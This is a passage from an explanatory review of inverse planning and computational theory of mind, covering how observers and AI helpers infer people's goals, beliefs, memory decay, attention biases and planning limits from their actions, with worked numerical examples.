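TrueBelief fails on beliefs because a student who knew that the Lebanese truck was there would have had no reason to walk to it and back. NoCost's failure is more surprising, because it does represent beliefs. In the worked example, the detour is informative about the student's beliefs because walking takes effort. If both walks took no effort, a student who likes Korean food best would lose nothing by looking round the building first. Removing the effort therefore raises the probability that Korean is his favourite from 4% to 36%, and lowers the probability that he expected the Mexican truck from 90% to 54%, barely above its prior.

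MotionHeuristic is a more serious rival, because it predicted belief ratings almost exactly as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that most of its predictions fall into two clusters, with little variation within either. The second experiment is better evidence for their view, because MotionHeuristic did much worse than the full model there, even with 48 fitted weights instead of 10. The full model's 0.91 for desires also needs careful interpretation. The model predicted well how ratings differed between the seven basic types of scenario, but within a type, its predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings.

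### Rewards and personal costs

Small children seem to reason about effort too. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people assume from an early age that others choose whatever brings the most reward for the least cost. In their formal version, the utility of a plan is

U(plan) = R(final state) − Σ C(action)

where R is the reward for the outcome and the sum adds up the cost of every action on the way. Softmax choice then determines which plan the person picks. Both R and C belong to the individual. Two cookies are better than one for nearly everybody, and a long walk is harder than a short one, but some people like cookies more than others and some find walking harder.

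An observer who separates how much a person wants something from the effort of getting it can tell which actions reveal the most about desire. Someone who climbs a ladder for an orange must want it quite badly, whereas someone who picks one up from the table may hardly care. Refusals reveal more when the effort is small. A person who won't reach across the table for an orange doesn't want it, but a person who won't climb the ladder may want it a good deal.

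Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested this with five-year-olds and two puppets. One puppet preferred crackers to cookies, and the other liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children tended to choose the one that preferred crackers. Being unable to climb would explain why that puppet passed up the food it liked better, while the other puppet had no reason to climb. Neither puppet had tried to climb, so the children could not have seen one struggle. The reasoning is the same as in the story of Janice and her high shelf, except that the children knew the preferences and had to infer how hard the climb was for each puppet.

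Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that the naïve utility calculus is a theory of how people *think* others act, and that real people often depart from it. In their example, someone fails to help when helping would have been easy, and an onlooker concludes that this person did not care, when in fact they meant to help and planned badly. An AI helper that used the calculus unchanged would make the same mistake.

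### Planning only part of the way

Bad planning is also relevant to a practical problem. Step 2 of the calculation requires the observer to solve a planning problem for every hypothesis, which is far too much work in most realistic settings. One test problem in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) involves attacks on a network of up to ten servers. It has 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ possible states, too many to compute the best action in each.

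The solution is to model the limits on people's own planning. People tend to plan a few steps ahead, act, and think again. In the model, a person searches through possible futures until a mental budget runs out, heads for the most promising state found so far, and plans again on arrival or when something unexpected happens. The budget is set at random each time and is often medium-sized but rarely very large. The search favours states with a low sum of the cost of getting there and a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

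The observer's side of the method is called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*. It keeps a collection of guesses, or *particles*, each of which combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. When the person acts, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that better fit the action. To save computation, it extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or departs from it. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the observer copies those and drops the weak ones. It can bring back a goal that it dropped too early if the person later comes close to it.

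This lets an observer recognise a goal that the person is failing to reach. In one maze, each key opens a single door and then disappears. A player who wants the blue gem needs two more keys but uses the first one straight away on the nearest door, and gets stuck. A method that assumes people can always reach their goals would rule out the blue gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method infers that the player wants it, because a short-sighted player who wanted the blue gem would open that door.

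They compared Sequential Inverse Plan Search with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to compute a full policy for every goal. In the maze game, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the right goal first in 74% of problems after a quarter of the moves, and took an average of 0.86 seconds per move. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning took 154 seconds per move, and because its planning had not converged, its accuracy never rose above 33%, the same as guessing between the three gems. With the servers, accuracy halfway through was 87% for Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 5% for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. But in a small taxi game with only 125 states, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning was faster, and by three quarters of the way through it was also more accurate, at 92% against 67%.

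Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the rival method an unfair advantage by supplying every path in advance, so that its planning could focus on the states that mattered. With this advantage, the rival was more accurate than their own method in all four games by the three-quarter mark. So the main benefit of partial plans is that they are feasible for an observer to compute. They may also be closer to how people interpret each other's actions. In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals of players in ten mazes. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with the rival, even with its advantage. The rival did badly when a player turned back, because it models errors as independent at each move, which makes a whole retreat look like a series of separate mistakes.

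Most of the imperfect players in these tests were simulations that planned exactly as the method assumes. Five real people also played, and the method identified their goals 79% of the time in the maze game and 73% of the time in a word-building game, again at the three-quarter mark. An observer may want to estimate a person's limited search capacity in its own right, as well as allow for it when inferring goals.

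### Language models inside the calculation

All these observers choose from a list of goals that a researcher wrote. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes one way to do without the list. The observer suggests possible goals based on what it sees, then checks each one by inverse planning. For instance, when somebody stacks a block marked "i" on one marked "n", the word "pink" becomes a candidate.

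Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can suggest possibilities in far more settings than a word game. They can also turn a description in words into a formal version of the scene, as in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), an early system of this kind. An ordinary planning program then finds the most efficient route to each goal, and the system uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is given the observed actions.

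Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, have a language model write the hypotheses and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. They then compute the posterior from these estimates with ordinary arithmetic. They tested this on a version of the food trucks task with three restaurants. A diner walks past a Chinese restaurant and then a Mexican one, finds the Japanese one closed, and goes back to eat Chinese. The best explanation is that he prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican. Their method gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48%. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model the method uses, gave it 1% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still walked away, the method gave the hypothesis only 0.3%.

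Gelpí and colleagues also tried letting the language model do the final arithmetic. GPT-4o did about as well as before, but some smaller models did much worse. Across ten paths, the complete method with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with an exact Bayesian calculation. They had no human judgments for this task, so their claim that the method matches human intuition relies on the earlier food truck results.

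Another of their examples is closer to a situation a helper would face. Carol is planning a surprise party for her colleague Alice and watches what she eats. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but on three of four occasions she eats something else because she is ill or has little choice. The method assigned 37% probability to the two hypotheses about Thai and Indian food. The language model on its own assigned them 5% and mostly concluded that Alice likes plain food. The difference comes from step 3. Someone who is ill will probably eat something plain whatever her tastes are, so the observer should learn almost nothing about her tastes from that choice.

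A researcher still has to decide which mental states to include. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand over this decision as well. Their system starts with the smallest model that might answer a question and scores it by

U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has all the probability. If the score is too low, the system adds a variable, such as a goal, or includes an earlier moment. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her seeing, and she starts to arrange them. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. When the model includes only the scene, her observations and her beliefs, yes and no are equally likely. The system then adds her goal and her action, since a florist who wanted a beautiful bouquet would not use roses that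 she knew were damaged.

Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 81% correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 83% for a version in which researchers chose the variables. But its scoring rule rewards confidence, so a model that leaves out something important can still pass if it gives a firm answer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that their system sometimes misses a relevant mental variable.

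Large models know more about everyday life, but they are expensive to train further. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, get round this by training a small model to predict people's actions and using it to correct a large one:

corrected probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

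If training doubles the small model's probability for "opens the fridge", the large model's probability for that action also doubles, before rescaling. Step 3 then uses the corrected probabilities as likelihoods.

Several of these systems have been tested on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about the goals and beliefs of people searching for things in a simulated flat.

| Who answers | Correct answers on MMToM-QA |
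|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44.0% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 75.5% |
| Planner of Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues | 81.3% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 95.0% |
| People | 93.0% |

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIP-ToM. It uses the same language model as AutoToM, so its improvement over AutoToM must come from the method around the model. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done, and uses each event as evidence only for conclusions that the event can support. In one example, Jessica wrongly tells Kevin that a magazine is in the cabinet. If she thought it was there, she made an honest mistake, but if she thought it was on the table, she was probably misleading him. In a separate test, the researchers moved objects while a character was not looking. Adding the separate records raised the system's accuracy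 about that character's beliefs from 22% to 99%.

People now do slightly worse than the best system on this test, but a test with fixed answers cannot show whether a system is unsure when it should be. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared graded ratings, using the original food-truck animations. In its system, a language model reads the instructions and pictures, then writes a small program that describes the world and the mental states the person might have. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then infers the person's mental states.

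The system's ratings correlated with people's at 0.75 for desires and 0.80 for beliefs. OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that reasons at length before answering, reached 0.45 and 0.52. When the language model wrote the same program but then answered the questions itself, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.03. A correct description of the situation was evidently not enough, and most of the improvement came from the explicit inference.

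o3 did about as well as the full system on four of five variants of the maze game. It fell behind (0.52 against 0.75) when the instructions said that a key could open several doors. Ying and colleagues' system works only in grid-like worlds, and someone has to specify which actions are possible, including obvious facts such as that people can't walk through buildings. Much stronger language models have appeared since these comparisons, so the advantage of adding explicit inference may have changed.

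### What sharing a burrito reveals

People do many things together, and then an observer may also want to know what they are to each other. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat a relationship as part of the surroundings, much like a wall. A wall makes some actions tiring, and a formal relationship makes some actions awkward. They add this awkwardness to the cost of an action:

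cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^m

I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1. Risk is how much the action exposes two people to each other, and m sets how quickly the discomfort fades as intimacy grows.

Suppose that Alice and Bob buy one burrito and both bite into it. They could have cut it in half with a knife, which takes an effort of 2 but involves no awkwardness. Let biting have a risk of 4, and let m and β both equal 1. For two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, biting has an awkwardness of 3.6, so they do it 17% of the time. For a couple with an intimacy of 0.9, the awkwardness is 0.4, so they do it 83% of the time. Since the couple is about five times as likely to bite, the bite is good evidence that Alice and Bob are close. If the nearest knife is at another truck and fetching it takes an effort of 5, the colleagues bite 80% of the time and the couple 99%, so the bite is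 very weak evidence of closeness.

In six experiments with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues found that people reason in this way. Participants read short stories in which two people shared something riskily, shared it carefully or did not share it. When participants knew the relationship, they took a risky bite as stronger evidence of a strong desire for the food if the pair were colleagues than if they were a couple. When they did not know the relationship, they took a risky bite as a sign of intimacy, but less so if the pair were very hungry or had no easy alternative. The model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgments at about 0.99. A standard inverse-planning model without the discomfort term made nearly the same predictions whatever the relationship was. The weights that fitted the food stories also worked for stories about sharing a bed, a hairbrush or a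 secret.

The food stories were set in the United States, and customs about sharing food differ elsewhere. The model also treats the pair as a single planner, so it cannot represent a case in which Bob takes a bite and Alice would much rather he hadn't. A helper that relied on the model might mistake her discomfort for closeness.

### Do people really compute all this?

Baker and colleagues say their theory describes what people infer and leaves open how they infer it. This is their answer to the objection that people who watch the student turn back do not solve six planning problems, and do not feel as if they do. They claim that conclusions about desires and beliefs depend on each other, and that a person could reach them without considering every combination at once. For example, an observer might first assume that the student did not know which truck was behind the building, infer his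 desires from his path, and then use those desires to infer what he had believed.

In the worked example, this shortcut gives nearly the same answers as the full calculation. An observer who assumes the student thought the two trucks equally likely would conclude with 96% probability that he likes Mexican best. Treating this as certain, the observer would then conclude with 92% probability that he expected the Mexican truck. The full calculation gave 96% and 90%. The shortcut saves little computation with three desires and two beliefs, but with a hundred of each, it considers 200 possibilities instead of 10,000.

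Chen and colleagues suggest another way to reduce computation. Most earlier models compare an action with everything else the person could have done, but a human observer probably thinks of only a few alternatives. In their model, a language model proposes a handful of things the pair might have done, such as fetching a knife or leaving, and the Bayesian calculation covers only those. They do not claim that people recall alternatives the way a language model generates them.

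These replies make the theory more plausible but harder to test, since a good shortcut produces nearly the same ratings as the full calculation. Researchers would have to look for cases where the two produce clearly different ratings. One such case occurs just after the student walks past the Korean truck. An observer who tracks desires and beliefs separately would assign about a 25% probability to the student both loving Mexican food and expecting the Lebanese truck. The full calculation assigns 4%, because such a student would have stopped for Korean. Baker and colleagues asked people to rate desires and beliefs separately, so their data cannot show which answer people would give.

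## How can an observer infer the limits of a person's memory, attention and planning?

An observer can infer the limits of a person's memory, attention and planning by inverse planning, just as they can infer desires and beliefs. The hard part is specifying the forward model. Most of the models so far account for mistakes with a single parameter, β, in a softmax choice rule. This rule predicts the same error rate in any two situations whose options have the same values, whereas a limit on memory, attention or planning produces particular kinds of mistakes in particular situations.

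*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the walls make the route to the orange star harder to work out without making it longer, the agent goes to the blue star instead. A softmax model of choice can't explain this change because its predictions depend only on the value of each route, which has stayed the same.

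Suppose the agent chooses the orange star in ten easy mazes and the blue star in ten hard ones. Softmax fits these choices best with β at zero, which treats each one as a coin toss and gives the whole record a probability of about one in a million. A model in which the agent can search only a short way, and which predicts each choice with 95% confidence, gives the same record a probability of 36%. The choice of model also affects how an observer would help. With β at zero, the agent seems not to care which star it reaches, but if its search is too short, it wants the orange star and a hint about the first turn would get it there.

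### A fading record

Zhu and colleagues model a forgetful person, such as their phone owner, as someone who reasons correctly from a corrupted memory. They tested this model in a *T-maze*, a classic test of working memory. A simulated person starts in a corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and each of the two arms at the top leads to a different object. Going to the arm whose object matches the one in the room earns a reward, which shrinks with every step. The wrong arm earns nothing.

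The limit on memory is a decay rate θ, the probability that the person forgets each stored sighting of the object at each step. If θ is 0.4, the person has a 22% chance of remembering a single sighting after three steps. Someone who looks three times in a row before setting off has a 37% chance of remembering at least one sighting three steps after the last look, so lingering in the room can be worth the delay.

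Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a good policy for each of 11 memory decay rates from 0 to 1. At a rate of 0, the simulated person has perfect memory, so they take one step down to see the object and go straight to the matching arm. At 0.4, they take extra looks before leaving. At 0.7, they set off, forget, and go back to check. At 1, they skip the room and guess, since looking would only waste time.

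The observer can see where the person goes and what they could have seen, but not what they still remember. Zhu and colleagues infer the person's memory and its decay rate together using *particle filtering*, which updates a set of weighted guesses, much as Sequential Inverse Plan Search does for goals and plans.

Here the particles come in two layers. Each outer particle is a possible decay rate, and it has its own collection of inner particles, which are guesses about what a person with that decay rate remembers at the moment. When the person acts, the observer takes four steps:

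1. Age every guessed memory by one step, dropping sightings at random at the decay rate it belongs to.
2. Work out what a person with that memory would believe about the maze.
3. Find the probability of the observed action for someone with that belief and that decay rate.
4. Give more weight to the guessed memories that made the action likely, and to the decay rates whose guessed memories did so on average.

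An example with invented numbers shows how the two layers work. The observer considers decay rates of 0.1 and 0.7 equally probable, and the person saw the ball two steps ago. Someone who remembers the ball turns back 2% of the time, and someone who has forgotten it turns back 90% of the time. Out of 100 guessed memories for each rate, about 81 still contain the ball at 0.1, and about 9 do at 0.7. The person then turns back, which had a probability of 19% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one, so the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 81%. Even if the decay rate is 0.1, the probability that the person has forgotten the ball this time rises from 19% to 91%. A helper can use the inner layer, the guessed memories, to decide whether to remind the person now, and the outer layer, the decay rate, to decide how much help the person will need tomorrow.

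Nested particle filtering, an approximation, takes far less computation than exact inference. With |S| possible states and t steps, exact inference takes time proportional to |S|ᵗ × t!, because the observer has to consider every way in which the record could have decayed. Nested particle filtering takes time proportional to the number of decay rates × the number of guessed memories for each rate × t × |S|. For 20 states, 10 steps, 11 decay rates and 100 guessed memories for each rate, the first expression is about 4 × 10¹⁹ and the second is 220,000.

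Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with every decay rate. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, with most of the improvement in the first two or three trips through the maze. Different rates can be hard to tell apart at first. When the true rate was 0.4, the probability was initially concentrated around 0.4 and 0.6, and the observer needed more trips to settle on 0.4.

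The researchers then built an assistant that could stay quiet, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them which way to go. It received a small penalty for a reminder and a larger one for a direction. The assistant knew where the goal was, but it had to infer the person's decay rate and current memory. After training, it mostly left people alone if their decay rate was 0.3 or lower. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and directions, and the reminders often came just before the final turn. From 0.9 upwards, it relied more on directions, because the person would forget a reminder almost at once.

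The experiments used only simulated people, and the researchers wrote the rules for how those people responded to help. The simulated people always believed a reminder, and they followed a direction only when they were unsure. The observer knew exactly how the maze worked and what kind of forgetting to look for, so it had to infer only the rate of forgetting. The experiments therefore show that actions in this maze are enough to identify that rate if the memory model is right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

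Particles can represent other weaknesses too. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, describe a person who asks a self-driving car to help them eat healthily. The person wants to reach a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation whenever a doughnut shop is close. If the car takes the shortest route, the person takes the wheel at the shop and regrets it later. A car that predicts this can propose a detour two steps longer, which the person may accept because overriding the car isn't worth the two steps saved. Each particle is a complete account of how the person might see the task, with the resulting policy computed in advance. The people in these experiments were also simulated.

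### What a driver leaves out

A person can plan badly because they never noticed something, even if they forgot nothing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. It builds on *value-guided construal*, a theory that people choose such pictures for their usefulness. An overtaking driver needs to keep in mind the slower car and any car in the passing lane, but can leave out a car parked at the roadside if it makes no difference to the best plan.

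The theory scores each picture by its *value of representation*:

VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|

C is the set of objects in the picture, and |C| is the number of objects, so each extra object adds one point of mental effort. π_C is the policy that would be best if those were the only objects on the road. V(s, π_C) is the value of that policy on the real road, where the driver can still hit objects that the picture omits.

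Banerjee and colleagues add biases, which may come from experience. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota probably watches for ice more than someone from southern California. The probability that a driver uses picture C is

P(C | s) ∝ exp( VOR(s, C) + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C) )

where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the picture and λᵢ is the bias towards that type. A negative λ for ice is a tendency to overlook it.

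Steering round an ice patch might be worth 6 points, because the driver could otherwise slide into a traffic cone. Including the patch adds 6 and subtracts 1, for a total of 5, so an unbiased driver includes it more than 99% of the time. A λ of −10 for ice lowers the total to −5, and the driver includes the patch less than 1% of the time. If the patch is beside a parked car, so that avoiding it is worth 40, the total is 29 and the same driver almost certainly includes it. In a demonstration by Banerjee and colleagues, a simulated driver with a λ of −10 drives over one ice patch and avoids another. With a λ of −100, the driver crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

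To infer the biases, the observer considers every picture the driver might have had. For each one, it multiplies the probability of the observed path under that picture by the probability that a driver with given biases would use it, then adds up the results. Banerjee and colleagues look for the biases that make this sum largest, which gives a single best estimate rather than a posterior.

The method was tested on 1,000 simulated drivers in small grid worlds. Each driver had random biases between −50 and 50 towards ice, cones and parked cars, and drove five times through each of 25 scenes. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. The estimates matched the true biases well for ice and cones but poorly for parked cars, because parked cars matter so much to the plan that a driver usually attends to them whatever the driver's bias.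 A bias that never changes what a driver does is harmless for the moment, but an observer can't tell from safe driving how close the driver is to overlooking a car.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether an observer could ignore attention and use unusual tastes to explain the behaviour of a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, along with adjustable noise and impatience. Even the best fit was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed one and largely avoided the other. The researchers picked this scene to show that such a failure can happen, so the test doesn't measure how common the failure is.

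The last test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recordings from real roads. A trained driving program controlled one car, while the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths. Hiding vehicles from the program imitated inattention. In one motorway scene, the program drove almost normally when the only visible vehicle was the one ahead that it had to pass. When the only visible vehicle was behind it, the program drove straight for its destination and crashed.

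Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers on real roads. The drivers differed in how much they attended to vehicles in front of them, vehicles heading the same way and vehicles coming closer. The method needed about 12 minutes of driving from each driver to recover these biases reliably. Each simulated driver kept the same mental picture of the road for a whole nine-second drive, whereas a real driver would probably revise it if, for example, a child stepped off the kerb.

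### How far ahead a person plans

In the maze with the two stars, the limit was on planning itself. Jacob and colleagues represent it as a budget, n, which is how long a person's planning runs before it stops. The observer doesn't know the budget on any one occasion, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(n | person) P(a | s, R, n)

The sum runs over n. R stands for the rewards, which the observer can estimate at the same time, and P(n | person) describes how often this person plans briefly or at length.

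Jacob and colleagues avoid running the planning process separately for every budget by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search of 20 steps includes the searches of 1 to 19 steps, so a single long run supplies every term in the sum.

They compared the budget model with rivals in three tasks. The maze task had five simulated agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The other two tasks used records of real people. In a colour-naming game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. If two of the colours could pass for purple, a speaker who thinks about the listener may call the bluer one "blue". The budget in this game is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. In chess, it is the number of positions a search program examines before choosing a move.

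| Task | Who acted | Accuracy of the rival model | Accuracy of the budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze | Simulated agents | 20% | 44% |
| Colour meant, players grouped by skill | People | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour meant, games grouped by difficulty | People | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next chess move, players grouped by rating | People | 43.8% | 44.2% |

In the mazes and the colour game, the competing model was a form of softmax choice. In chess, the competing model held the amount of search fixed and varied how much players relied on that search rather than on their first instinct.

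The budget model's large advantage in the mazes is expected because the simulated agents planned exactly as it assumes. It also recovered their budgets almost perfectly, while the estimates of β were similar for all five agents. With real people, the gain in prediction nearly disappears. The better argument for the model is that its budgets agree with other facts about the players. In the colour game, a model of a speaker who never considers the listener fitted the weakest players, while a mixture of speakers who do and speakers who don't fitted the stronger ones. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The rival model's parameter showed a similar but weaker pattern.

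These budgets described whole groups, such as all players in one band of ratings. A helper needs to know about one person, whose foresight may also vary from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this variation. Its model contains a separate policy for each planning depth, all with the same rewards, and mixes them according to the situation. In two simulated road tasks with human participants, the model predicted behaviour in unseen episodes better than a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred depth also correlated with separate psychological measurements, an outside check that the memory and attention studies lack. But when the researchers repeated the training on the motorway task, the estimated changes in depth agreed only weakly between runs, so the estimates are not yet reliable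 enough for an observer to tell when a given driver stops thinking ahead.

### A wrong idea of the controls

Someone who keeps crashing may misunderstand how the steering works rather than lack the ability to steer. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people who act sensibly given a mistaken belief about what their actions do. In an MDP, this means the person plans with their own version of T, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The observer computes Q from that version and models the person's choices with softmax as usual.

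In one simulation, a user steers a dot to a target with arrow keys. The keys change the dot's acceleration, but the user thinks that they set its speed and that the dot has no inertia. The dot therefore overshoots, and the user swings it back and forth around the target. The method recovered this misunderstanding from the user's key presses.

To do so, the observer has to know what the user is trying to achieve in more than one task. If the user always heads for the same target, the observer could explain any key press by supposing that the user thinks every key leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore have each user attempt several tasks, so that a single belief about the controls must explain the user's behaviour in all of them. They also try assuming that the user intends something possible in the real world, which helps when the user's confusion is consistent, such as always mixing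 up the same two buttons.

Their experiment with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The 12 participants crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, where forces are weaker. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out what effect the player expected from each key press and chose the action that would come closest to that effect in the real game. With the assistant, participants landed far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

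The experiment offers less evidence about individuals than it may seem to. The assistant learned from earlier participants' games, not those of the person it was helping, and a model based on that person's own games turned out to be the same. So any misconception it found is one that players share. The cause may also not be a misconception. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how something works but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to plan with. A player with slow reactions might also play as if the game were slower, and would also benefit from the assistant, which cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. Asking players to predict where the craft will drift, with no time pressure, would help distinguish these explanations, because players who predict correctly and still crash already understand the physics and need a slower game.

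### When the model gives no formula

Each of these methods needs the probability of an action under each hypothesis, but for many models of the mind, nobody can write that probability down. These models are programs that imitate a person's eye movements or memory step by step, and anyone can run them to see what they do.

*Likelihood-free inference* replaces the missing probability with simulations. In the version that *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes, the observer chooses values for the person's limits, runs the program repeatedly, and measures how far the simulated behaviour is from the real behaviour each time. The observer then uses the proportion of runs that come within a chosen distance ε in place of the likelihood.

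Suppose a person takes three seconds on average to find a command in a menu, and the observer wants to know how often they remember the menu's layout. The observer considers three equally probable answers, 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, runs the program 100 times for each, and counts the runs that come within a tenth of a second of the real average. If 4 runs pass at 20%, 30 at 50% and 16 at 80%, the posterior probabilities are 8%, 60% and 32%. A smaller tolerance ε makes the approximation more accurate but requires more runs, because fewer of them pass. An observer who compares only average times also loses any information in the person's eye movements.

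One of the paper's two examples is a computationally rational model of menu search. Each new setting of the model's limits takes about two hours to simulate, because the program has to learn the best policy for a person with those limits. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the researchers used *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical estimate of the distance between simulated and real behaviour at every setting. It uses that estimate to pick the next settings to try, favouring those that look promising or are unlike any tried so far. With 20 computers, 420 runs took 28 hours.

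The researchers used data from real people searching eight-item menus to estimate how long people's eyes rest on an item, how long they take to select the target, and how often they recall the layout. The estimates that best fit the data were 150 milliseconds of rest per item and a 22% chance of recalling the layout. But earlier research puts the average rest at between 225 and 400 milliseconds. With a prior that reflected this, the estimates changed to 220 milliseconds and 58%. Adding information about eye movements more than doubled the recall estimate because the limits jointly determine how long a search takes.

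The researchers also computed separate posteriors for seven people. Three closely resembled the group as a whole. One person appeared to have very short rests and a very long selection delay, which could be a real peculiarity, a fault in the recording, or a strategy that the model doesn't include. A helper has reason to investigate such an odd result before adapting to it.

The paper's other example is an ACT-R model of how people get faster at a new kind of arithmetic. Automatic fitting reduced the model's error by 16% compared with values that its creators had set largely by hand, although the researchers had to measure the error on the same data they used for fitting. They also found that no sensible values of the four limits they varied could reproduce people's times on one level of difficulty. A thorough search like this can therefore show that adjusting those values is not enough to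 correct a model.

An inference that takes 28 hours is too slow for a helper that needs to know whether someone has forgotten a menu. Researchers now often use *amortised inference*, which does the slow computation in advance. They simulate many people with different limits and train a neural network to estimate those limits from the simulated behaviour. Applying the trained network to a new person then takes very little computation. Such a network normally works for only one model of the mind. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) introduces CogFormerV2, which covers a range of models of decision-making. Researchers can change which limits to estimate, which to hold fixed and how many observations to include without retraining it.

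*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies the same approach to planning and memory together, using a network that estimates how many steps ahead someone plans and how much they can hold in working memory. The network also estimates how much an observer would learn about these limits in each of five environments. The choice of environment can matter more than the number of observations. If the best option is obvious one step ahead, someone who plans three steps ahead will usually act just like someone who plans only one.

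## How does adaptation to an environment enter the inference?

An observer has to consider where a person learned their habits, because an action that looks like a mistake in one place may be a good habit from another. A British visitor to France may look right out of habit before stepping off the kerb, although the nearest cars come from the left. A careless pedestrian would look the wrong way about half the time, whereas the visitor might do so 90% of the time. If the observer initially thinks carelessness is nine times as likely as the British habit, five wrong looks in a row raise the probability of the British habit from 10% to 68%.

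Herbert Simon compared human rationality to a pair of scissors whose blades are the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment. According to Wikipedia's article *Bounded rationality*, the image illustrates how minds make up for limited resources by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon asks for an account of rational behaviour that fits both the actual capacities of organisms and the environments they live in. Methods for estimating memory, attention and planning deal mainly with the limits of the mind.

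*Rational analysis*, which the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990, starts with the environment and works out which behaviour would suit it, while assuming as little as possible about how the mind produces that behaviour. Anderson and Schooler applied this to forgetting. They argued that the chance of needing a piece of information falls over time, so forgetting it can be the best thing to do. For example, if the chance of needing a phone number today is one divided by the number of days since its last use, it is 10% after ten days and 1% after a hundred. An observer who estimates how fast someone forgets may therefore be measuring how well that person's memory fits their past environment, rather than a defect.

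### The best policy for a mixed past

Lewis and colleagues combine the two blades in what they call an *optimal program problem*. A program is the set of instructions a mind runs, and it determines the person's policy. The solution is the policy π* that computational rationality attributes to the person, here with the average over past surroundings written out:

π* = arg max over π in Π(c) of Σ p(e) E[ U(h) | π, e ]

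As before, Π(c) is the set of policies within the person's capacities, and U(h) is the utility of what happens. The sum runs over the environments e that shaped the person, and p(e) is how common each one was. The environment where the observer now watches the person affects the policy only if it is one of these.

Suppose someone can't tell at a glance whether a menu is in alphabetical order. If they jump to where a command would be alphabetically, they find it in 1 second in an alphabetical menu and 4 seconds in a jumbled one. Reading from the top takes 2.5 seconds in either. If 80% of the menus in their past were alphabetical, jumping took 1.6 seconds on average, so it is the better policy, even though it takes 1.5 seconds longer than reading in a jumbled menu. Someone who could recognise the order at a glance would jump in alphabetical menus and read jumbled ones from the top.

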